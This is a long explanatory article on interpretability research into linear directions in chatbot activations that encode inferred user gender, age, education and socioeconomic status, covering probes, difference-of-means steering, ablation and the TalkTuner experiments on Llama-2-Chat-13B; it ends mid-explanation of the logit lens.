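# Linear directions that encode what a chatbot infers about its user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status

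## What a chatbot infers about its user, and where the inference is held

Chatbots often answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a chatbot questions chosen because the answers were likely to vary with the user's gender, including "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" That question doesn't state the user's gender, so a chatbot that recommends a low bun with pearl pins, or a side parting and a little pomade, has inferred a likely gender.

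A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. The network computes with long lists of numbers. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that they can read the model's estimates of a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status (SES, a person's standing in income, work and class) from these numbers. They use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can see only the text output of closed systems such as GPT-5.

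### Activations and directions

Software first splits a conversation into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, each vector has 5,120 numbers. A given token's vector starts out the same in every conversation, and a stack of layers then revises it based on the preceding text.

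Each layer makes two additions. An attention module brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

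h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the vector that enters layer ℓ, h′(ℓ) is that vector after attention has added its output, and h(ℓ) is the vector that leaves the layer. Because layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation.

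Suppose a user going to a formal event mentions a dress halfway through a message. Attention can carry information from the vector for "dress" into the vectors of later tokens, up to the last one before the reply. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that last position, so what the dress suggests about the user can affect that word only if it reaches that position in some form.

There is little reason to expect any one of the 5,120 numbers to stand for gender. Nothing in the design of the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, and the individual units of a network often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers also suspect that models encode far more concepts than they have dimensions, which would force concepts to share them. So researchers look for a direction, which is a vector in the same space that specifies a fixed pattern of increases and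 decreases across all 5,120 numbers. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the products. They read the total as the strength of the trait.

This procedure rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the sum just described approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour to match. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces interest in the hypothesis partly to a 2013 finding that subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single gender vector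 separated both pairs. Even then, the pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

A strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has a direction. Counterexamples have largely refuted it, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is only that some concepts have directions. This is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is a concept without one. Barez and colleagues therefore treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the location within it, the concept and the dataset.

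Their warning applies quite strongly to gender. One study in their survey tested whether a direction turns nouns such as "king" into "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse. The gender of the person typing is a third concept, and evidence about nouns does not carry over to it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that much of the literature conflates: that a trait can be read from an activation, and that the model uses it when composing the answer. To establish the second claim, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes too.

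### The user model

The proposal that chatbots model their users came before the evidence for it. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do, and that the system's model of its user would be one of the most useful things to display. Their example came from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms when a user asked for help picking clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress.

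Viégas and Wattenberg conceded that the switch proved little, because the statistics of the training text would produce it in any language model with a long enough memory, even one with no representation of the user. They guessed that ChatGPT nevertheless had an internal gender feature, that the mention of a dress changed it, and that the same feature was active in English, where grammar does not reveal it. They called the argument "tentative and untested" and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they cited experiments from their own laboratory, by Chen and colleagues, as a sign that finding and using such features might be feasible.

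Their notion was broad. It took in a chatbot's judgement of whether someone had been a "good user", a phrase from a notorious conversation with Microsoft's Bing. The experiments since then have mostly dealt with plainer things. In the sense that matters for them, a user model is the set of estimates about the user that a chatbot carries in its activations. (The word "model" does double duty here: the user model is something inside the language model.)

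A single message can contain several kinds of information about people, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a user might write, "I'm a woman looking for a retirement present for my father, ideally from a shop that takes a student card." She states her gender but not her age or education, though the student card suggests that she is fairly young and still studying. Researchers call such a hint an implicit cue, and any inference from it may be wrong. The message also describes someone other than the user, a man of about retirement age.

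An activation late in this message could carry traces of all of these details. A direction that separates older users from younger ones in a researcher's examples might therefore respond to the father's retirement, and a careless researcher could conclude that the daughter is in her sixties. Stated traits are a different problem. If a user has written "I'm a woman", a direction that registers female may only reflect that statement, which is a much less interesting finding than an inference from a hobby.

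The kind of cue can also affect a chatbot's answers. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements, names and conversation histories as ways of conveying the same traits. On one of its datasets, results differed slightly between users aged 18 to 34 and users over 55. The direction of that difference reversed when one kind of conversation history, rather than a statement in the prompt, conveyed the user's age.

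### What models can infer from text, and why asking them is not enough

Language models could guess an author's traits from text with some success before anyone looked for the linear directions that encode those traits. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post from the research training programme MATS, tested GPT-3.5 on essays that members of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. The model had to guess traits such as the author's gender from about 300 words at a time, and the post compared its guesses with the members' profiles.

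GPT-3.5 identified gender with 86% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for a baseline that used only how common each group was. Its accuracy was 79% for college education, against 55.6% for the baseline, and 82% for ethnicity, against 60.2%. It did less well on age. It sorted authors into those up to 30 and those over 30 with 66% accuracy, against 53.2%, but did slightly worse than the baseline on a score that also penalises misplaced confidence. For sexual orientation, its accuracy was 67%, well below the baseline's 93%.

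Some dating profiles contain words that give away the writer's gender, but when the researchers removed those profiles, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, so most of the signal lay in implicit cues. The profiles may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data, but accuracy on gender was still 80% on a newer set of student essays. However, people write dating profiles to describe themselves, which isn't the purpose of a request for help with a spreadsheet. The post also treated users as ordinary authors of text, although its writers expected chat training to give the current user a special role. The results are therefore good evidence that models can infer traits, but weaker evidence about what happens in a chat.

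A test on real conversation histories gave weaker results. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a much newer model, to name users' traits. Always guessing the most common group scored at least as well as the model on every trait except gender and English proficiency. The model scored 58.6% on gender, against 49.8% for this baseline, and 33.0% on education, against 59.7%.

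Some models will name a user's traits without evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) audited 18 models with 212 neutral questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They prompted each model to infer the asker's gender, race, socioeconomic status, education, and whether they lived in a city or the country, with two permitted values for each trait. The questions held no real evidence of these traits, so the right response was to decline. The audit counted how often models guessed anyway, but it could not score the accuracy of their guesses.

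GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the user's demographics nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Most models usually guessed that the user was male, white, urban, well off and well educated, though they tended to pick female for questions about care or household planning. In the cruise example, the model guessed a prosperous white woman from a city, on the grounds that women plan ahead for leisure travel.

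Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affect ordinary answers. For three models, they compared the answer to a plain question with answers to the same question for a male and a female user. The plain answer was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini attributed questions to men, the plain answer's average distance was 0.93 from the version for men and 0.96 from the version for women. A hidden guess could explain this, but so could the question's topic. A question about software might both prompt the guess "male" and pull the plain answer towards the version for men, without the guess influencing the answer.

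Asking a chatbot what it infers about its user is an unreliable way to find out, because the reply depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Panda and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage the models to decline, most of the guesses disappeared, although the questions and the models were the same. Companies also train chatbots to be careful about sensitive traits, and some chatbots refuse such questions outright. A chatbot that refuses may still hold an estimate in its activations, and that estimate may shape the advice it gives about hair or loans. Nor does a confident reply show that the guess affected earlier answers, since the question itself may have produced it.

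A chatbot also can't be relied on to explain its own answers. Chen and colleagues decided at the outset not to use such explanations, citing work in which models gave convincing but spurious accounts of their reasoning. Barez and colleagues review newer evidence that is slightly more favorable. Models can sometimes detect a concept that an experimenter has inserted into their activations, but in another experiment they predicted the randomness setting of their own text generation no better than they predicted other models' settings. Barez and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-knowledge is possible for certain tasks but not dependable.

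An experimenter can read a chatbot's activations even when it refuses to answer. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also did this, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a trait from activations. In some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama models, the probes did better than always guessing the most common group, except for education in one of the two datasets with Gemma. Kimi was not among the probed models, so these results do not directly compare asking a chatbot with reading its activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the conversations used by Chen and colleagues predicts the traits almost as well as their probes did, so high probe accuracy alone does not establish that a chatbot has a user model, though it does not rule one out.

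### Four traits and their labels

Chen and colleagues chose age, gender, education and SES because these traits are culturally central and bear on decisions such as hiring, college admission and loans. They divided each into a few groups:

| Trait | Groups |
|---|---|
| Age | child (under 13), adolescent (13–17), adult (18–64), older adult (over 64) |
| Gender | male, female |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college and beyond |
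| SES | lower, middle, upper |

These categories are coarse. For example, "adult" includes both a first-year student and someone about to retire. Other studies use even coarser categories, and some divide socioeconomic status only into poor and rich.

Chen and colleagues initially included non-binary as a third gender label. They dropped it after finding that both their artificial conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. They point out that male and female are still scored separately, so a user can score low on both or high on both. This leaves some room for people who fit neither label, but no score identifies them.

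All these groups are the researchers' categories. A classifier trained on lower, middle and upper socioeconomic status will assign every user to one of the three, even when the model has no estimate of that user's status. A direction that separates the groups cleanly may still track something that overlaps with status in the examples, such as talk of bills and budgets, rather than status as a sociologist would define it. Barez and colleagues note more generally that a network's concepts need not match any category people have named.

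## How a direction is found: trained probes and differences of means

To find a direction for one of these traits, researchers sort conversations into groups by the user's trait, run each conversation through the model and save the model's activations. They then either train a linear probe to separate the groups or subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The two methods often give different directions, and the direction that classifies users better is sometimes worse at changing the model's answers.

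### Collecting the activations

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), with equal numbers of each combination. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Without the neighbor, a probe for class could succeed by detecting the word "poor" anywhere in the message. They added 500 questions that disclosed nothing about the user, and translated a quarter of all the messages into ten languages so that the probes would depend less on English wording.

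Messages that state a trait give reliable labels. To check that the probes detected more than these statements, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested them on messages that implied a trait, for instance by mentioning that the user was a husband or a wife. Chen and colleagues instead had language models write whole conversations for imaginary users from each group. Those conversations contain more implicit cues, but the accuracy of their labels depends on how well the models portrayed the users.

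The researchers then have to choose which activations to use, since a model with 40 layers produces 8,000 of them for a conversation of 200 tokens. Studies of user traits usually take the activations at the last token, because attention can bring information there from everything before it. Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes that differ only in which last token they used. For their control probes, they used the last token of the user's message. For their reading probes, they added the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the [trait] of this user is", and used its last token. The added words help because the model is about to name the trait, so its best guess should be present in the activation. However, they may also prompt a guess that the model would not otherwise make.

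To choose a layer, researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that classifies new examples best. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose layer 20 of 40 in Magistral and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen3 this way. Other researchers choose layers by their effect on the model's output, using a technique called activation patching. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto. They focused on the places where this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Yan, Wu and Le (2026) chose their layers in a similar way in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*.

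Finally, the researchers test the probe on conversations that they left out of its training. This matters more than usual here because a linear classifier with fewer training examples than numbers in each example can almost always sort those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Chen and colleagues trained each probe on between 1,920 and 3,600 conversations, while each activation had 5,120 numbers. They held out 20% of the conversations for testing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split theirs into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four. If researchers also use the held-out conversations to pick the best layer, that layer's score will be slightly too high.

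### The logistic probe

A logistic probe converts an activation h into the probability that the user belongs to a group:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w is the direction found by training the probe. It contains one weight for each number in the activation h, and w·h is the sum of the products. The constant b sets the threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0 and about 0.88 when it is 2.

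Training searches for the w and b that minimise the following quantity over n labelled conversations:

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for users in the group and 0 for everyone else. The sum is large when the probe assigns a low probability to correct labels. The last term, called L2 regularization, penalises large weights. Without it, training on perfectly separable examples never converges, because doubling w raises the probability of every correctly predicted label. A larger λ gives smaller weights. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried four values between 0.001 and 1 and chose 0.01, based on a held-out tenth of their data.

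A single logistic probe separates two groups. For traits with more groups, Chen and colleagues used one-versus-rest training, with one probe per group. The four age groups therefore need four probes. One separates children from everyone else, another separates adolescents from everyone else, and so on. Each probe has its own direction, so there is no single "age direction". The direction for older adults could change if the comparison group had a different mix of younger users.

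### The difference of means

The other method needs no training. Researchers average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

They score a new activation by multiplying it by v, as they do with w. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression uses every training example to find a good boundary between them.

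Because v is simply the difference between two averages, it includes anything that differs on average between the groups. If the women in the examples ask about skincare more often than the men, v will point partly towards skincare. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that matched pairs reduce this problem, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. For example, two users might plan the same trip to Lisbon in nearly the same words, except that one mentions her husband and the other mentions his wife. The destination and tone contribute about equally to both averages, so they mostly cancel.

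The two methods are closely related. Suppose that the activations in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The logarithm of the odds that an activation came from group 1 is then

−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) + constant

Because Σ is the same in both terms, the parts that contain h squared cancel. What remains is w·h + b, with

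w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The ideal classifier is therefore a logistic probe whose direction is the difference of means, adjusted for covariance as in linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under these assumptions, logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. Their mass-mean method applies the adjustment only when the test examples come from the same source as the training data.

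### An example with two numbers

Imagine activations with only two numbers. Men and women are equally common among the users. The average activation is (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, and both groups have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Suppose the first number reflects both the user's gender and how formally the user writes, while the second measures only formality. In this example, women and men write equally formally on average, so the second number alone does not help predict gender.

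The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first number. The ideal probe's direction is the inverse of Σ multiplied by this difference. The inverse is (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]], so the product is about (5.6, −4.4), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees.

| Direction | Distance of each group's average score from the midpoint | Spread within each group (standard deviation) | Users classified correctly |
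|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Ideal probe, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 95% |

The probe does better because it uses the second number to correct the first. A user's first number may be high because of gender or formality. The probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number, which removes the variation that formality explains. The groups' averages stay as far apart as before, but each group's scores cluster more tightly around its average.

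### Steering and ablation

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + Nv

Here v can be any direction, including a probe's w, and N sets the strength. A negative N pushes the other way.

In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) moves the average man's activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which is the average woman's activation. Moving the first number equally far along the probe's direction requires adding (2, −1.6), which takes the activation to (1, −1.6). Among women whose first number is 1, the second number is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the steered activation is about 2.7 standard deviations from the centre. The added −1.6 also makes the user seem much less formal, which may itself change the answer. The −0.8 helps classify users because it removes interference, but it isn't part of the difference between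 men and women, so the probe's direction can be worse for steering even though it classifies better.

The example favours the difference of means because gender is the only thing that differs on average between its groups. In real data, the skincare problem could remove that advantage, so the two methods need to be compared by experiment. Marks and Tegmark did this with directions for the truth of a statement. They found the directions using statements about cities, then added them to activations for false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were closer, at 0.55 and 0.58. The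 logistic direction did slightly better when the researchers made true statements seem false in that model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. A small λ gives a direction close to the ideal probe, and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the difference of means.

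Researchers studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In every case, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classification was. The best classifiers ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, a near-optimal classifier steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means, while for sentiment the best classifier steered about as well as the difference of means.

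Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe's direction for steering without checking how well it steers. They computed their directions from a formula, so their results may not carry over exactly to trained logistic probes. The results are still relevant here because both Chen and colleagues and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered with the weights of trained probes. If steering with such a direction has little effect, the direction may be poorly chosen, rather than the user model being absent.

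The strength N is also hard to compare between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a push of length 8 would be large in Llama but negligible in Gemma. They therefore set the length of each push as a fraction of the activation's length.

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one:

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h = h − (v·h)v

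The vector v must have length 1. With v = (1, 0), ablation turns the activation (1.5, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). The amount it removes depends on the activation, whereas steering makes the same change to every activation. Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the average component along v in ordinary conversations is far from zero, setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state.

The choice of direction also matters for ablation. In the two-number example, removing the difference of means gives both groups the same average and leaves only formality, so no classifier can do better than 50%. Removing the probe's direction leaves the direction (0.8, 1), along which the groups still differ, so a new probe could classify 68% of users correctly. Removing a very accurate probe's direction may therefore leave much of the information about the trait in place.

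When a probe's weight vector w is zero, the slope of the logistic training loss, without its penalty, is proportional to the difference of means. If the groups have equal means, the slope is zero and no direction gives a lower loss than w = 0. LEACE, a method Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, applies this result to remove the whole subspace that linear classifiers could use, while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing the whole subspace matters for traits with several groups, since the means of four age groups can differ along up to three directions. LEACE protects only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might still recover the trait.

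### What high accuracy leaves open

A probe can score well by detecting the topic or wording of the conversations rather than the user's trait, a concern that *How High Is 0.6?* raised about Chen and colleagues' data. Matched texts help to rule this out by removing many differences in topic and wording in advance, and tests on new data can break any remaining link between topic and trait.

Marks and Tegmark worried that their truth probes might detect only whether a text was probable, so they trained other probes on probable and improbable text that made no factual claims. These probes were good at separating true from false statements about Spanish words, where true statements tend to be more probable. They did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, such as statements that contain "not". A similar test for gender would use conversations in which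 women ask about gearboxes and men ask about skincare, because a probe that detects topic rather than gender would misclassify most of these users.

Another possibility is that the probe, rather than the model, computes the trait. A model might have separate directions for dresses, pregnancy and prostate exams without ever combining them into an estimate of gender. A linear probe could predict gender accurately by taking a weighted combination of them, but the resulting "gender direction" would exist only in the probe.

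Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. For user traits, a researcher could assign each conversation topic a label by coin toss, give that label to every user who discusses the topic, and train a probe to predict it. If the probe does well on new conversations about the same topics, it can learn almost any grouping from the activations, and high accuracy on gender is weaker evidence that the chatbot represents gender. Shuffling the labels of individual conversations is a less informative check, because no probe can predict those labels for new conversations better than chance. It mainly reveals errors in the experiment.

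The model may also contain information that it never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found an example in Llama-2-7B. They trained regression probes, which predict a number rather than a group, on the birth years of named people. They then took two people, swapped the parts of their activations that lay along each probe's direction, and checked whether the model's guesses about their decades of birth changed to match.

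The probe without regularization had the lowest error on its training data, but swapping along its direction had almost no effect. The error in the decade after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap at all. For the best regularized probe it was 7.1, and for a direction trained specifically to change the answer it was 6.4. Emneby and colleagues trace the failure to directions in which activations barely vary. Along each independent axis of variation, a regression probe's weight is

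covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

When λ is zero and the variance is tiny, even a chance correlation produces a huge weight. The penalty prevents this.

Testing on new data exposed the bad probe in Llama but not in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unregularized probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the best regularized one and still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose λ for their logistic probes using held-out data, without an intervention test. Emneby and colleagues' theory doesn't cover logistic probes, but if the same problem occurs in them, choosing λ this way doesn't protect against it.

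*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains more generally why a probe's prediction and an intervention's effect can differ. Part of the gap resembles omitted-variable bias, the error of attributing to one variable the effect of another correlated with it. If older users write more formally and the model responds only to formality, an age probe will wrongly predict that changing the age estimate changes the answer.

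Steering and ablation test more directly whether a model uses a direction, but they need their own controls, because any large enough intervention changes a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared a direction meant to make models say "I don't know" with random directions that disturbed unrelated text equally. On questions where the models gave wrong and inconsistent answers, their direction raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. On another set of questions, where the models sometimes knew the right answer, steering with their direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the apparent improvement had little to do with the chosen direction.

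A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the researchers have correctly identified what the direction represents. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means direction for probable text scored 0.70 at making false statements seem true, even though it did poorly at distinguishing true statements from false ones across their datasets. They could not fully explain why. Similarly, a direction that makes answers more suitable for women could represent certain topics or a certain tone rather than the user's gender.

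### What it means to generalise across models

When researchers say a finding "generalises across models", they may mean that the same procedure works in each one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, for example, trained new probes for each of four models. Success in all four would suggest that many models contain linearly readable information about their users, but because each model gets its own probe, it would not show that the models represent users in the same way.

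A stronger claim is that different models make the same errors. For example, two models might both treat a female plumber as a man. To test this, researchers have to compare mistakes on individual users, because two probes can both be 90% accurate and misclassify entirely different people. Even shared mistakes may come from the probes' training data rather than from the models, if researchers trained both probes on the same stereotyped conversations.

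The strongest claim is that a direction from one model works in another after a suitable conversion. The conversion is needed because the models' activations may differ in length and their individual numbers don't correspond. Even within one model, comparing directions by angle can mislead. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that two probes may be nearly perpendicular and still detect equivalent features.

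To convert directions from model A to model B, Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through both and fitted a matrix M that predicts B's activations from A's. A steering direction v from A becomes Mv in B. Probes need a different rule because they score activations rather than move them, so the researchers fitted a second matrix, R, that predicts A's activations from B's. A probe w from A becomes Rᵀw in B. Apart from a constant, this gives the same score as using R to map B's activation into A's activation space and applying w there.

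The converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Converted differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The comparisons also involve only three models. The matrices fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

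Other studies have had similar partial success. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) converted directions for toxic language from two smaller Llama 3 models for use in the 8B model. In most cases they had much the same effect as the 8B model's own direction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) converted directions that make a model answer in a particular language, which worked well for some languages but not others. Converted directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

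Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a more restrictive conversion, a rotation, which can't stretch or distort the space. For each word, they calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted the rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to convert the directions for 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering performance of the best unrestricted linear conversion, which suggests that models from different families arrange words in similar ways.

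None of these four studies converted a direction for a user's gender, age, education or socioeconomic status, so their results are only indirect evidence about user traits.

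## Reading four traits from Llama-2-Chat-13B

The experiments on these four traits began with the 2024 work of Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg. A year earlier, those two had only guessed that a chatbot might have a model of its user. By 2024, other researchers had reported that a chatbot's activations represent its own internal states, according to Yida Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*. Chen's group used linear probes to look for similar representations of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B.

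The most debatable step in the method is adding the sentence "I think the [trait] of this user is" to each conversation for the reading probes. The probes were very accurate with this sentence, but it may have caused the model to make some of the guesses that the probes detected.

### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues used 13,900 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. Each trait has its own set of conversations, labeled only for that trait, so a conversation in the age set has no gender label.

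This design is simple, but it doesn't prevent the traits from correlating. A model role-playing a user with only some schooling may well write as a child, since most children have only some schooling. A probe for education could then succeed partly by detecting youth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem for the traits they studied by using every combination equally often.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the users from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for SES. There was no such check for education. High agreement means the intended trait is recognisable, but real people of that age or income may write quite differently. GPT-4 may agree with the labels because it shares the writers' stereotypes, a criticism later studies took up.

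The confusion that led the group to drop the non-binary label was this kind of failure. The classifiers had learned the writers' misconception along with the category, and they could also learn subtler misconceptions, such as ones about working-class users.

### Accuracy on held-out conversations

The table shows the accuracy of the reading and control probes on role-played conversations. The reading probes use the added sentence, and the control probes use the last token of the user's message. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, which trained a classifier on the same data using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings, without a language model.

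| Trait | Always guessing the most common group | Reading probe | Control probe | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SES | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The accuracy given for each reading probe is its highest validation accuracy at any layer, measured on the fifth of the conversations that the researchers held out. Each held-out set contained several hundred conversations, so sampling error alone could shift a score by one or two percentage points.

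Probe accuracy rose with depth. Some rise was inevitable because the added sentence always ends in "is", which has the same starting vector in every conversation, so a probe on that vector could do no better than chance. Any difference between the groups at later layers must have come from the rest of the conversation through attention. The rise therefore shows that the model brings information about the user to this position, but that information could be either an estimate of the trait or just traces of words that hint at it.

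Accuracy levelled off at about 300 to 500 conversations per group. For the four age groups, that means 1,200 to 2,000 in total, fewer than the 5,120 weights in each probe. The early plateau suggests a large and consistent difference between the groups, because accuracy would probably have kept improving with more examples if the difference had been faint or spread over many unrelated cues. However, consistent differences in wording could produce the same result.

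The word-count classifier shows that the wording was consistent. All four reading probes score within the classifier's margin of error. Every control probe scores slightly lower than the classifier, though for gender the gap is within the margin. The classifier did about as well when *How High Is 0.6?* gave it only the user's messages, with scores between 0.91 and 0.98. The cues are therefore in the user's own messages, and the classifier doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies.

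The age results suggest how a probe can benefit from such cues. GPT-4 recovered the assigned age group in 88% of conversations, while the reading probe did so in 98% of the held-out ones. The probe probably did better because it had trained on thousands of conversations by the same two writers and could learn how they portray a teenager or a pensioner. GPT-4 presumably relied only on general knowledge. The word-count classifier, whose only information about age came from these conversations, also reached 98%.

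The word-count classifier scored 0.95 on gender when trained and tested on GPT-3.5's conversations, but only 0.77 when trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. It scored 0.76 when trained on GPT-3.5's and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. *How High Is 0.6?* attributes drops of this kind partly to the style of the model that wrote the training conversations. But training on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations barely raised the gender score, which suggests instead that Llama-2-Chat put fewer gendered cues into its users' messages.

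Llama-2-Chat's conversations would therefore be a better test of the gender probes. Predicting gender from word counts alone leaves 23 percentage points of possible improvement on these conversations, compared with eight on the combined data. The published probe accuracies combine both writers, so we can't tell from them whether the probes do better than word counts on the harder half.

### Asking the model instead

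Chen and colleagues also asked Llama-2-Chat directly about the user. When asked for the user's gender, the model was right in only 10% of conversations, mostly because it refused to answer in 88% of them. When it did answer, it was right about five times out of six.

The researchers then forced the opening of the reply, so that the model had to complete a sentence about the user's gender. Accuracy rose to 0.86. The reading probe still did better, at 0.94, but it had been trained on labelled conversations by the same writers and could adjust to their habits. That training may explain part of the eight-point gap, rather than information in the model that its replies did not reveal.

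To see what happened to the guess inside the model, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally chooses its next word by rescaling the activation from its last layer, L, and multiplying it by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(h(L))

The logit lens does the same with the activation from an earlier layer ℓ:

scores(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

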